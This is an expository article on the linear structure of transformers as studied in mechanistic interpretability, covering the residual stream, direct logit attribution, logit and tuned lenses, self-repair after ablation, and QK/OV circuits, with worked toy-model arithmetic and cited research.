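# Linear structure in the mechanistic interpretability of transformers

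## The parts of a transformer and the linear algebra that describes them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the vectors it computes at each point inside it while processing an input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled binary into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such reverse engineering into decomposition (breaking the network into simpler parts), description (guessing what each part does) and validation (testing the guess). It considers a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour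 or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. One of its examples is a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

Most mechanistic interpretability research studies transformers because they are the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that transformers are amenable to this kind of analysis because they consist of separate modules that pass information on by addition. Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in matrices, so linear algebra is the natural way to describe it. A toy model small enough to work out by hand can introduce most of the terms.

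### One token, start to finish

A decoder-only transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a toy model keeps three numbers for each position in the prompt "black cat".

**Embedding.** The model first looks up a vector for each token. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two vectors are added entry by entry, and scaling a vector multiplies every entry by the same number. If "black" is (1, 0, 1) and "cat" is (2, 1, 0), their sum is (3, 1, 1), and twice "cat" is (4, 2, 0). The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every later component adds its output to it. In real models, this vector has hundreds of entries, or tens of thousands in the largest.

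The entries of a vector are its coordinates in a basis, a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to build every other vector in exactly one way. The usual basis for two dimensions is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) and (1, −1) also form a basis. For example, (3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Ignoring normalisation, one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. So there is no reason to expect the seventh entry of a residual stream vector to mean anything by itself.

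Researchers study directions, which are vectors considered without their length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, which can be written as the length-one vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one vector has length one, the dot product is how far the other extends along its direction. For example, (2, 1) extends 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along (0.6, 0.8). Two vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

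**Attention.** An attention head moves information between positions. It first multiplies each residual stream vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking the dot product of each row of the matrix with the vector. This is a linear map, which means that the image of a sum is the sum of the images, and doubling the input doubles the output. If the query matrix has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it sends "cat" to (2, 1) and twice "cat" to (4, 2). If the key matrix has rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the key for "black" is (1, 1) and the key for "cat" is (0, 2).

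The score "cat" gives to "black" is the dot product of the query for "cat" and the key for "black", (2, 1)·(1, 1) = 3. A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the only other score is the one "cat" gives to itself, (2, 1)·(0, 2) = 2. The head divides both scores by the square root of the query's dimension, here √2, and applies softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides each result by their sum. The attention weights are about 0.67 for "black" and 0.33 for "cat".

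The value matrix, with rows (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 0), gives (3, 0) for "black" and (0, 3) for "cat". The attention-weighted mixture of these is about (2, 1). An output matrix with columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) turns this into 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). The head adds this result to the stream at "cat", which becomes (4, 2, 3).

Whatever the input text, this head can only add combinations of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These combinations form a plane through the origin of the three-dimensional space, which makes them a subspace. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from given directions by adding and scaling. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can output. Multiplying the toy's output matrix by its value matrix gives a matrix with rows (0, 0, 3), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3). The last row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. Real heads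 are far narrower relative to the stream, often with 64 or 128 dimensions in a stream of thousands.

**MLP layer.** The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works at each position separately. It multiplies by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through an activation function, and multiplies by an output matrix. Take two neurons with input rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). On (4, 2, 3) they give 2 and −1. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, which leaves 2 and 0. If the first neuron's output column is (1, −1, 0), the layer adds (2, −2, 0), and the stream at "cat" is now (6, 0, 3). (An actual MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.)

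**Normalisation.** Modern models rescale the vector before every attention and MLP layer, and once more at the end; the toy model does it only at the end. LayerNorm, the classic version, subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, which turns (6, 0, 3) into (3, −3, 0). This is an orthogonal projection onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). It removes the vector's projection onto the direction of (1, 1, 1), which is (3, 3, 3), the only multiple of (1, 1, 1) that leaves a perpendicular remainder, and keeps that remainder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also describes the step as a projection, onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). Papers on transformers also use "projection" loosely for any multiplication by a matrix.

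LayerNorm then divides by the standard deviation, √6 here, which gives (1.22, −1.22, 0). Doubling the input to (12, 0, 6) gives the same result, whereas a linear map would double the output. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square.

LayerNorm ends by multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned constant. This is an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a constant shift. For example, the affine map that doubles the first of two entries and then adds (1, 0) sends (3, 4) to (7, 4). It isn't linear, because it sends the zero vector to (1, 0), and linear maps send the zero vector to itself. Putting a 1 in front of the input vector lets a single matrix include the shift. In this example, the matrix with rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) sends (1, 3, 4) to (7, 4). *Beyond Components* (2025) uses this method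 to write the weights and biases of both attention and MLP layers as single matrices.

**Unembedding.** The unembedding matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. If the rows are (2, 0, 1) for "sat", (1, 0, 0) for "ran" and (0, 1, 0) for "the", and the gains are one and the constants zero, the logits are 2.45, 1.22 and −1.22. A final softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02.

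A real model has many layers of attention and MLP before the unembedding; GPT-3 has 96. Since every component adds its output, the final vector before normalisation is the embedding plus all those outputs.

### Linear and nonlinear steps in one layer

| Step | Kind | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean (LayerNorm only) | Linear | One residual stream vector |
| Divide by the norm, up to a constant | **Nonlinear** | All entries of one residual stream vector |
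| Apply gains and constants | Affine | The rescaled vector |
| Query, key and value matrices | Linear, or affine with biases | The normalised vector at each position |
| Query-key scores | Bilinear | A query and a key, usually from two positions |
| Softmax over attention scores | **Nonlinear** | All scores of one head from one query position |
| Mix the values | Linear for given attention weights | Attention weights, and values from all visible positions |
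| Attention output matrix | Linear, or affine with biases | The mixed value vector |
| MLP input matrix | Linear, or affine with biases | The normalised vector at one position |
| Activation function | **Nonlinear** | One number per neuron |
| MLP output matrix | Linear, or affine with biases | All neuron outputs at one position |
| Add to the residual stream | Linear | The stream vector and the component's output |

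A query-key score is a product of two activations, so it is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. Doubling the toy's "cat" vector on the query side takes the score of "black" from 3 to 6, and doubling both vectors takes it to 12. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this property. The paper warns that rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, make the query and key maps depend on position. It also warns that a score does not explain an attention weight by itself, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at other positions too. If the toy's score for "cat" rose from 2 to 3, the weight on "black" would fall from 0.67 to 0.5, even though the score for "black" had not changed.

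The mixing step also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. The lecture notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe every operation in an attention layer apart from softmax as linear, and add that a transformer with a fixed attention pattern would be linear. The second claim is the more reliable one, for a model without MLP layers or normalisation. Removing softmax while letting the scores vary would not make the layer linear, because doubling every input would multiply the scores by four and the values by two, and so the head's output by eight.

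Newer architectures differ in the details. Llama 3 has a gated MLP, SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of the activation function by another linear readout of the same vector. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and choosing them is another nonlinear step. But *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists RMSNorm, SwiGLU and softmax as the obstacles to a linear account of Llama 3.2. These occur in the same three places as in the table.

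### Why few nonlinearities do not make a nearly linear function

Research on making transformers run faster has measured how much of their computation is matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) sorts the operations into matrix multiplications, normalisations (including softmax) and element-wise steps such as biases and activation functions, and finds that matrix multiplications are by far the most compute-intensive. For GPT-2 on a sequence of 8,192 tokens, *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) puts matrix multiplication at 99.43% of all arithmetic operations and softmax at 0.56%. The nonlinearities are sparse in the sense that they occur at a few kinds of place, with large matrix multiplications in between.

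This is a fairly weak sense. The figure is somewhat misleading even as a measure of running time, since that same softmax took 22% of the running time on an Nvidia H100 chip. The number of nonlinear steps is also large, since two normalisations, a softmax and an activation function in each of 96 layers make 384, and each step handles many numbers at once. Most importantly, a step's share of the arithmetic does not show how much the output depends on it.

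A network with two inputs and two neurons can compute exclusive-or, which no matrix can compute, even with a constant added. The input matrix computes x − y and y − x, ReLU is applied to both, and the output matrix adds the results. The output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every affine function f satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), but for exclusive-or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

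Without the ReLU, the network computes (x − y) + (y − x), which is zero for every input. Applying two matrices in a row is always equivalent to applying a single matrix, which here is the zero matrix. The network therefore depends on the ReLU for all its nonzero outputs, even though the ReLU takes less computation than any other step. We can still describe the network as linear at any particular input, since it computes x − y at (1, 0) and y − x at (0, 1). But the matrix depends on the input, and most ways of handling nonlinear steps run into some version of this problem.

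### Three claims about linearity

The claim that transformers are linear inside can mean different things. One meaning is that their operations are mostly linear, which is a fact about the architecture and holds for random weights as well as trained ones. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) lists the clearest cases: the additive residual stream, the value and output matrices of attention, and the unembedding.

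Or they may mean that the model represents some property of its input linearly, so that a linear or affine function of an activation recovers the property. This is an empirical claim about a trained model, and building the model mostly from linear operations does not guarantee it. Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers x and y from the exclusive-or example. Together they determine whether exactly one of them is 1, but no direction in their plane separates the two cases. After the two-neuron MLP, a single number separates them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim can be tested only once the model, the place in the model, the property and the set of inputs are specified. Their definition requires that a matrix and a constant predict the property from the activation with an average error below a stated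 tolerance. Researchers usually look for this matrix and constant by fitting a linear probe.

Finally, they may mean that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat this as a logically distinct claim. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the next matrix has the single row (1, 0). A probe may read b perfectly even though changing b has no effect on the output. Testing whether the model uses a representation therefore requires changing the activation and observing the output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes a series of increasingly strong tests. A probe that works on familiar inputs may have picked up a coincidence, such as the position of a red mug that was always the target in training. A better probe still tracks the property when the experimenter alters the parts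 of the input on which the property depends. Only an edit to the activation that changes the robot's actions shows that the model uses the signal.

Trained networks also show a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into learned features and removed some of them. Removing features that the probe shared with the model flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. Many of the features that the probe weighted seem to be readable but have little effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In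 the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little of the count. Swaps can locate positions that matter, but they don't show whether those positions carry the count itself or an intermediate signal used to compute it.

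## The residual stream as a sum of contributions

The toy model's final stream vector at "cat" is the sum of what the embedding, the attention head and the MLP layer wrote: (2, 1, 0) + (2, 1, 3) + (2, −2, 0) = (6, 0, 3). More layers only add more terms, because no component overwrites the stream. Take GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. If x₀ is the embedding at some position, and a₁, m₁, a₂, m₂ and so on are what the attention and MLP layers add there, the vector that reaches the final normalisation is

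x = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

Each attention term in the sum splits further into one term per head. Implementations usually stack the mixed value vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's vector by its own block, and adding the results.

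An MLP layer's term can also be split into one term per neuron. The layer multiplies its output matrix by the vector of neuron activations, which adds up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching neuron's activation. The columns are the same for every input, so only the activations change the output. In the toy model, the layer's output was 2 times (1, −1, 0), plus 0 times the other neuron's column.

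Leaving constants aside, the final residual stream of GPT-2 small is a sum of 157 terms: the embedding and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each MLP layer's output can be split further into 3,072 terms, one per neuron.

The sum is exact, but each component's output depends on what earlier components wrote, so the terms are not independent computations. We also usually can't divide an MLP term into a part due to the embedding and a part due to an earlier head. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from the embedding and −3 from a head. It outputs ReLU(−1) = 0, but applying ReLU to each input separately and adding the results would give ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2.

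### Direct logit attribution

Each logit is a dot product with the final residual stream vector, which is the sum of the components' outputs. Dot products distribute over sums, so each component adds its own amount to the logit. Direct logit attribution computes these amounts.

Researchers often apply it to the difference between two logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference is the dot product of the final vector with one token's row minus the other's. In the toy model the row for "ran" was (1, 0, 0) and the row for "the" was (0, 1, 0), so the logit-difference direction is (1, −1, 0) (left at its natural length, √2). Suppose another small model has the same unembedding and these three contributions:

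| Component | Contribution | Along (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Attention head | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1, 3) | −1 |
| Sum | (3, 2, 4) | 1 |

The head favours "ran" by 2 and the MLP layer favours "the" by 1, so "ran" wins by 1. The embedding raises both logits by 1, which has no effect on the choice between them. The MLP layer wrote the longest vector of the three, but most of it lies along the third coordinate, which this comparison ignores. (The final normalisation divides all the contributions by the same number, and researchers hold that number at its value from the actual run.)

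The embedding's own term depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow that one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". A transformer with no layers would have only this term.

### How layers communicate through the stream

The same arithmetic works between any two components. The product of a later layer's input matrix, through which it reads, and an earlier layer's output matrix, through which it writes, shows how strongly the later layer responds to each thing the earlier one can write. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They can connect distant layers, although the model's code contains no such matrix.

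In the toy model, the MLP layer's input rows are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the head's output columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their product has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Applied to the head's mixed value vector, (2, 1), it gives 1 for the first neuron and −2 for the second. The embedding contributes 1 to each. The totals are 2 and −1, the same inputs as before, but the separate contributions show that the second neuron would have been active without the head. If the head had written only along (1, 1, 1), its virtual weights to both neurons would have been zero, because (1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to both input rows.

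Components can therefore use different subspaces as separate channels. A head is much narrower than the stream, so it can write to a small subspace that only some later layers read. Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models the embedding and unembedding mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers.

Even so, the stream has too few dimensions for every neuron to have its own perpendicular direction, so its contents must overlap. In a 50-layer model with four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP layer, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have written to the stream by the halfway point, and as many have yet to read from it.

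Anything written to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. A neuron can cancel a vector by reading along its direction and writing the opposite. If a two-dimensional stream holds (3, 4), a neuron that reads along (0.6, 0.8) gets 5, and if its output column is (−0.6, −0.8), it adds (−3, −4), leaving (0, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mostly to their own position and write roughly the negative of what they read. They caution that these components may delete information only under certain conditions.

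Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements in several models showing that the norm of the residual stream also grows exponentially from layer to layer. An early contribution therefore makes up a smaller and smaller share of the normalised vector unless something reinforces it, even if nothing deletes it.

### Special coordinates in trained models

Rotating the stream together with the matrices that read from it and write to it leaves the model unchanged, so nothing in the architecture favors features lining up with coordinates. If a feature lay along a random direction in a 1,280-dimensional stream, one unit of it would change each coordinate by about 1/√1280, or 0.03.

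*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates of a trained model's residual stream take unusually large values. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, the paper's threshold for outliers. The paper also measures kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has many extreme values and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are approximately normally distributed, so a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but applying a random rotation to the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

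They then looked for the cause of the outliers. LayerNorm depends slightly on the basis, since it subtracts the mean and has a separate gain for each coordinate, but a version without either property produced outliers that were, if anything, more extreme. They also considered rounding errors. Rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss, which suggests that the model did not need outliers in particular coordinates for numerical precision. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream.

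The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam scales the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not consider this explanation proven, but later experiments have strengthened the case for it. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 12-million-parameter model that developed special coordinates with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing these estimates. This variant and a change to softmax together cut the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

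*BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001% of the parameters, significantly disrupted models of the BERT family. The size of the effect varied in the other models tested, including GPT-2. A model can apparently learn to depend on coordinates that would not have stood out under a different optimiser.

The alignment also extends beyond a few extreme values. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is tiny, but the original coordinates did better in all 12 comparisons. An optimised rotation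 gave clearly better matches than the original coordinates. A single coordinate is therefore slightly more informative than a random direction, but still a poor first guess at where a feature lies.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so one can apply the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). It keeps the contributions already added to the sum and sets all later ones to zero.

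When applied to the toy model's embedding of "cat", the lens gives "sat" and "ran" equal logits of 1.22 and "the" a logit of 0. After attention, it gives 2.45 for "sat", 1.22 for "ran" and −1.22 for "the", which are already the final values.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings usually progressed from nonsense or crude guesses to something near the final prediction, often well before the last layer. For a text that ended at "an aut", an intermediate reading gave "oreceptor" as the continuation, and later layers gave "oregressive". The input token mostly disappeared from the top guesses after the first layer.

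The method assumes that intermediate layers already use the final layer's directions for tokens. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. nostalgebraist notes that a model could perform the same computation while rotating its activations at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist also suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the existing basis is easy, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) encourages many small changes.

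Other models fit this assumption less well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens often failed on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. It also systematically gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The bias between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits.

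They trace the failures to two causes. Later layers' contributions may have an average far from zero, so replacing them with zero gives the unembedding an input unlike any it normally receives. The pattern of variation in the stream also changes from layer to layer, partly because of the outlier coordinates. The tuned lens corrects for both by applying an affine map, Ah + b, to the activation h before unembedding. The vector b stands in for the average later contribution, and the matrix A converts the layer's directions to the final layer's. Each layer has its own map, trained to make the lens's output match the model's final distribution.

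On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was less biased. Maps trained at one layer also worked fairly well at nearby layers, which suggests that the directions change gradually.

However, the map can add information it learned in training. If an early layer represents only that the text is in French, the map can learn that "le" is a likely next token and predict it, even if the model has not yet computed any prediction. The tuned lens therefore shows what an affine map can predict about the output, which may be more than the model has computed by that layer. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and removing them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens is not relying mainly on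 irrelevant correlations. The result does not show that every early reading is an intermediate step in the model's computation.

Both lenses also express an activation only as a prediction of the next token, and a reading at one position can miss information held at another. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. At the position where the model made the prediction, "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. But at the word's first occurrence, the lens continued to show it unusually clearly through the layers, and attention could still fetch it from there.

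The limitation may matter more for activations that have little to do with the next word. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to language models that take in images as sequences of vectors, called visual tokens. Even with maps trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, the tuned lens gave a share of interpretable readings only 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens for one pair of language and image models, and it did worse than the logit lens for the other three pairs.

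### From direct contribution to importance

A component can affect the output both directly, through the term it adds to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. The components with the largest direct contributions are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter most. Components at earlier token positions can affect the output at the last position only indirectly, because what they add enters the sum there only after an attention head moves it.

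McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the direct effect of changing a component from the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when all other components keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when later components can respond. They measured both on 1,209 factual prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. To remove a layer's contribution, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt, a method known as resample ablation.

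Removing an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, as expected for layers whose outputs later layers use. But for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was surprising because removing a layer should destroy its direct contribution and perhaps damage later computations too, making the total effect at least as large as the direct one. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

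Late MLP layers compensated differently. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was missing. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Other researchers had suspected that dropout was teaching models to have backups.

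*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the experiment to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

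Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no backup component. In the toy model, the embedding, head and MLP layer contribute 1, 1 and 4 along the direction that separates "ran" from "the". The final normalisation divides the total of 6 by the stream's standard deviation, √6, to give a logit difference of 2.45. Removing the MLP layer, the largest direct contributor, reduces the total to 2 and leaves the stream at (4, 2, 3). The standard deviation of this stream is only 0.82, so normalisation again gives a logit difference of 2.45.

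The effect in real models is smaller. Rushing and Nanda estimate that changes in the normalisation scale compensate for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe the figure as a rough indication. The result also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with zeros shrank the normalisation scale on all of the tokens where the head contributed most, while resample ablation did so on about 91% of them.

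Neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output account for more of the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

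It is still unclear why models compensate for ablated components. Ablation may put a model in a state that no real input produces, so some of the compensation could be a side effect of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda also discuss the possibility that many components read the current prediction from the stream and correct whatever error remains. If one of them is missing, a later one would correct the error instead. This would fit the gradual convergence seen through the logit lens, but it would not explain why some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, seem to have no backup.

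When repair is only partial, researchers can still find the main components behind a behaviour in most cases, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and an important head tends to stand out even if ablation understates its effect. Borderline components are harder to judge. Repair may hide almost all of one component's effect and none of another's, even if their direct contributions are similar, so a search based on ablation would discard the first and keep the second.

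## Attention heads as pairs of low-rank matrices

In a standard attention head, the query, key, value and output matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O) affect the model's output only through two products. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues based their analysis of small transformers on describing heads by these two products, which is exact if biases and normalisation are ignored.

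### The QK and OV circuits

Take a position with stream vector x that attends to a position with stream vector y. Before scaling, the score is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The symbol ᵀ marks the transpose, which turns a matrix's rows into columns. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, written W_QK, is the QK circuit. In the toy model, its rows are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It maps "black", (1, 0, 1), to (1, 1, 0), whose dot product with "cat", (2, 1, 0), is 3, the same score as before.

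Since W_O is linear, the head could apply it before mixing the values and get the same result. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head's output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The product W_O W_V, written W_OV, is the OV circuit. The toy's OV circuit sends "black" to (3, 0, 3) and "cat" to (0, 3, 3). Mixing these with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 gives (2, 1, 3), as before.

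Both products are square matrices with one row and one column per dimension of the stream. Their rank is at most the head dimension, because each head first turns its input into queries, keys and values with that many entries. In GPT-2 small, W_QK has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries and a rank of at most 64. The query, key and value matrices therefore each map a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero, though the subspaces may differ. Implementations keep the four matrices separate because multiplying by the full products would be much slower.

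### Why query and key coordinates have no meaning of their own

Suppose we double the first coordinate of every query in the toy model and halve the first coordinate of every key. The query for "cat" changes from (2, 1) to (4, 1) and the key for "black" from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). Their dot product is still 3. More generally, we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix Λ and W_K by the inverse of Λᵀ. The two changes cancel in the product, so W_QK and the model's outputs stay the same. We can make the same kind of change to W_V and W_O.

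Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that lengths and angles among queries or keys are therefore not properties of the function the model computes. In the toy example, the rescaling raises the cosine of the angle between the keys for "black" and "cat" from 0.71 to 0.89 without changing any output. The paper's practical example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they suggest comparing two keys by how much the scores would change, on average, if one replaced the other. This measure gives the same result for both sets of weights.

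Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y, where R(τ) is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the two tokens. A head with RoPE has a separate QK matrix for each distance, each still with rank at most the head dimension. RoPE also restricts the change of coordinates Λ, which must now leave the scores unchanged at every distance. If each pair rotates at its own speed, Λ can only scale and rotate each pair separately. For a 64-dimensional head, that leaves 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Scaling the pairs by different amounts still changes lengths and angles. RoPE does not affect the OV circuit.

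### One attention layer as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues first applied the two products to a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Let tᵢ be the one-hot vector for the token at position i, which has a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding. Multiplying everything out gives

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

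where h runs over the heads. This is a path expansion: it turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. The direct path, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token. Each head adds one term, and its matrix W_U W_OV W_E (a longer relative of the virtual weights between layers) gives the amount by which each attended token would raise or lower each logit. In the same way, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the score between any two tokens, apart from the effect of position.

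The logits are not yet linear in the tokens, because the attention weights also depend on them. If one runs the model once, records every attention weight, and runs it again with the attention weights fixed at those values, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the one-hot vectors. Researchers freeze other nonlinear steps in a similar way.

The frozen model matches the original exactly on the recorded text but not necessarily on any other. If we replaced "black" with "the" in the toy's prompt, the frozen head would still give that position a weight of 0.67. Freezing also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. When Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", their analysis with frozen attention showed that information came from the "B" token, but not why the model had attended to that option rather than the others.

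### Skip-trigrams and the errors they force

Each head term links an attended token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams, because other text can come between the attended token and the current one. In one of their examples, the current token "K" attends to "Israel" and the head makes "nes" more likely, which continues the word "Knesset". Many other skip-trigrams involve copying. A tokenizer may encode " Ralph", with a leading space, as one token but split "Ralph", without the space, into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

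A head stores these triples in factored form. The QK circuit relates the attended token to the current token, and the OV circuit relates the attended token to the next one, but neither relates all three. If a head raises the logit of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay", both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and the OV circuit must raise both logits whenever the head attends to "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. It can attend more strongly from "in" than from "at", but the ratio between the boosts to "mind" and "bay" stays the same.

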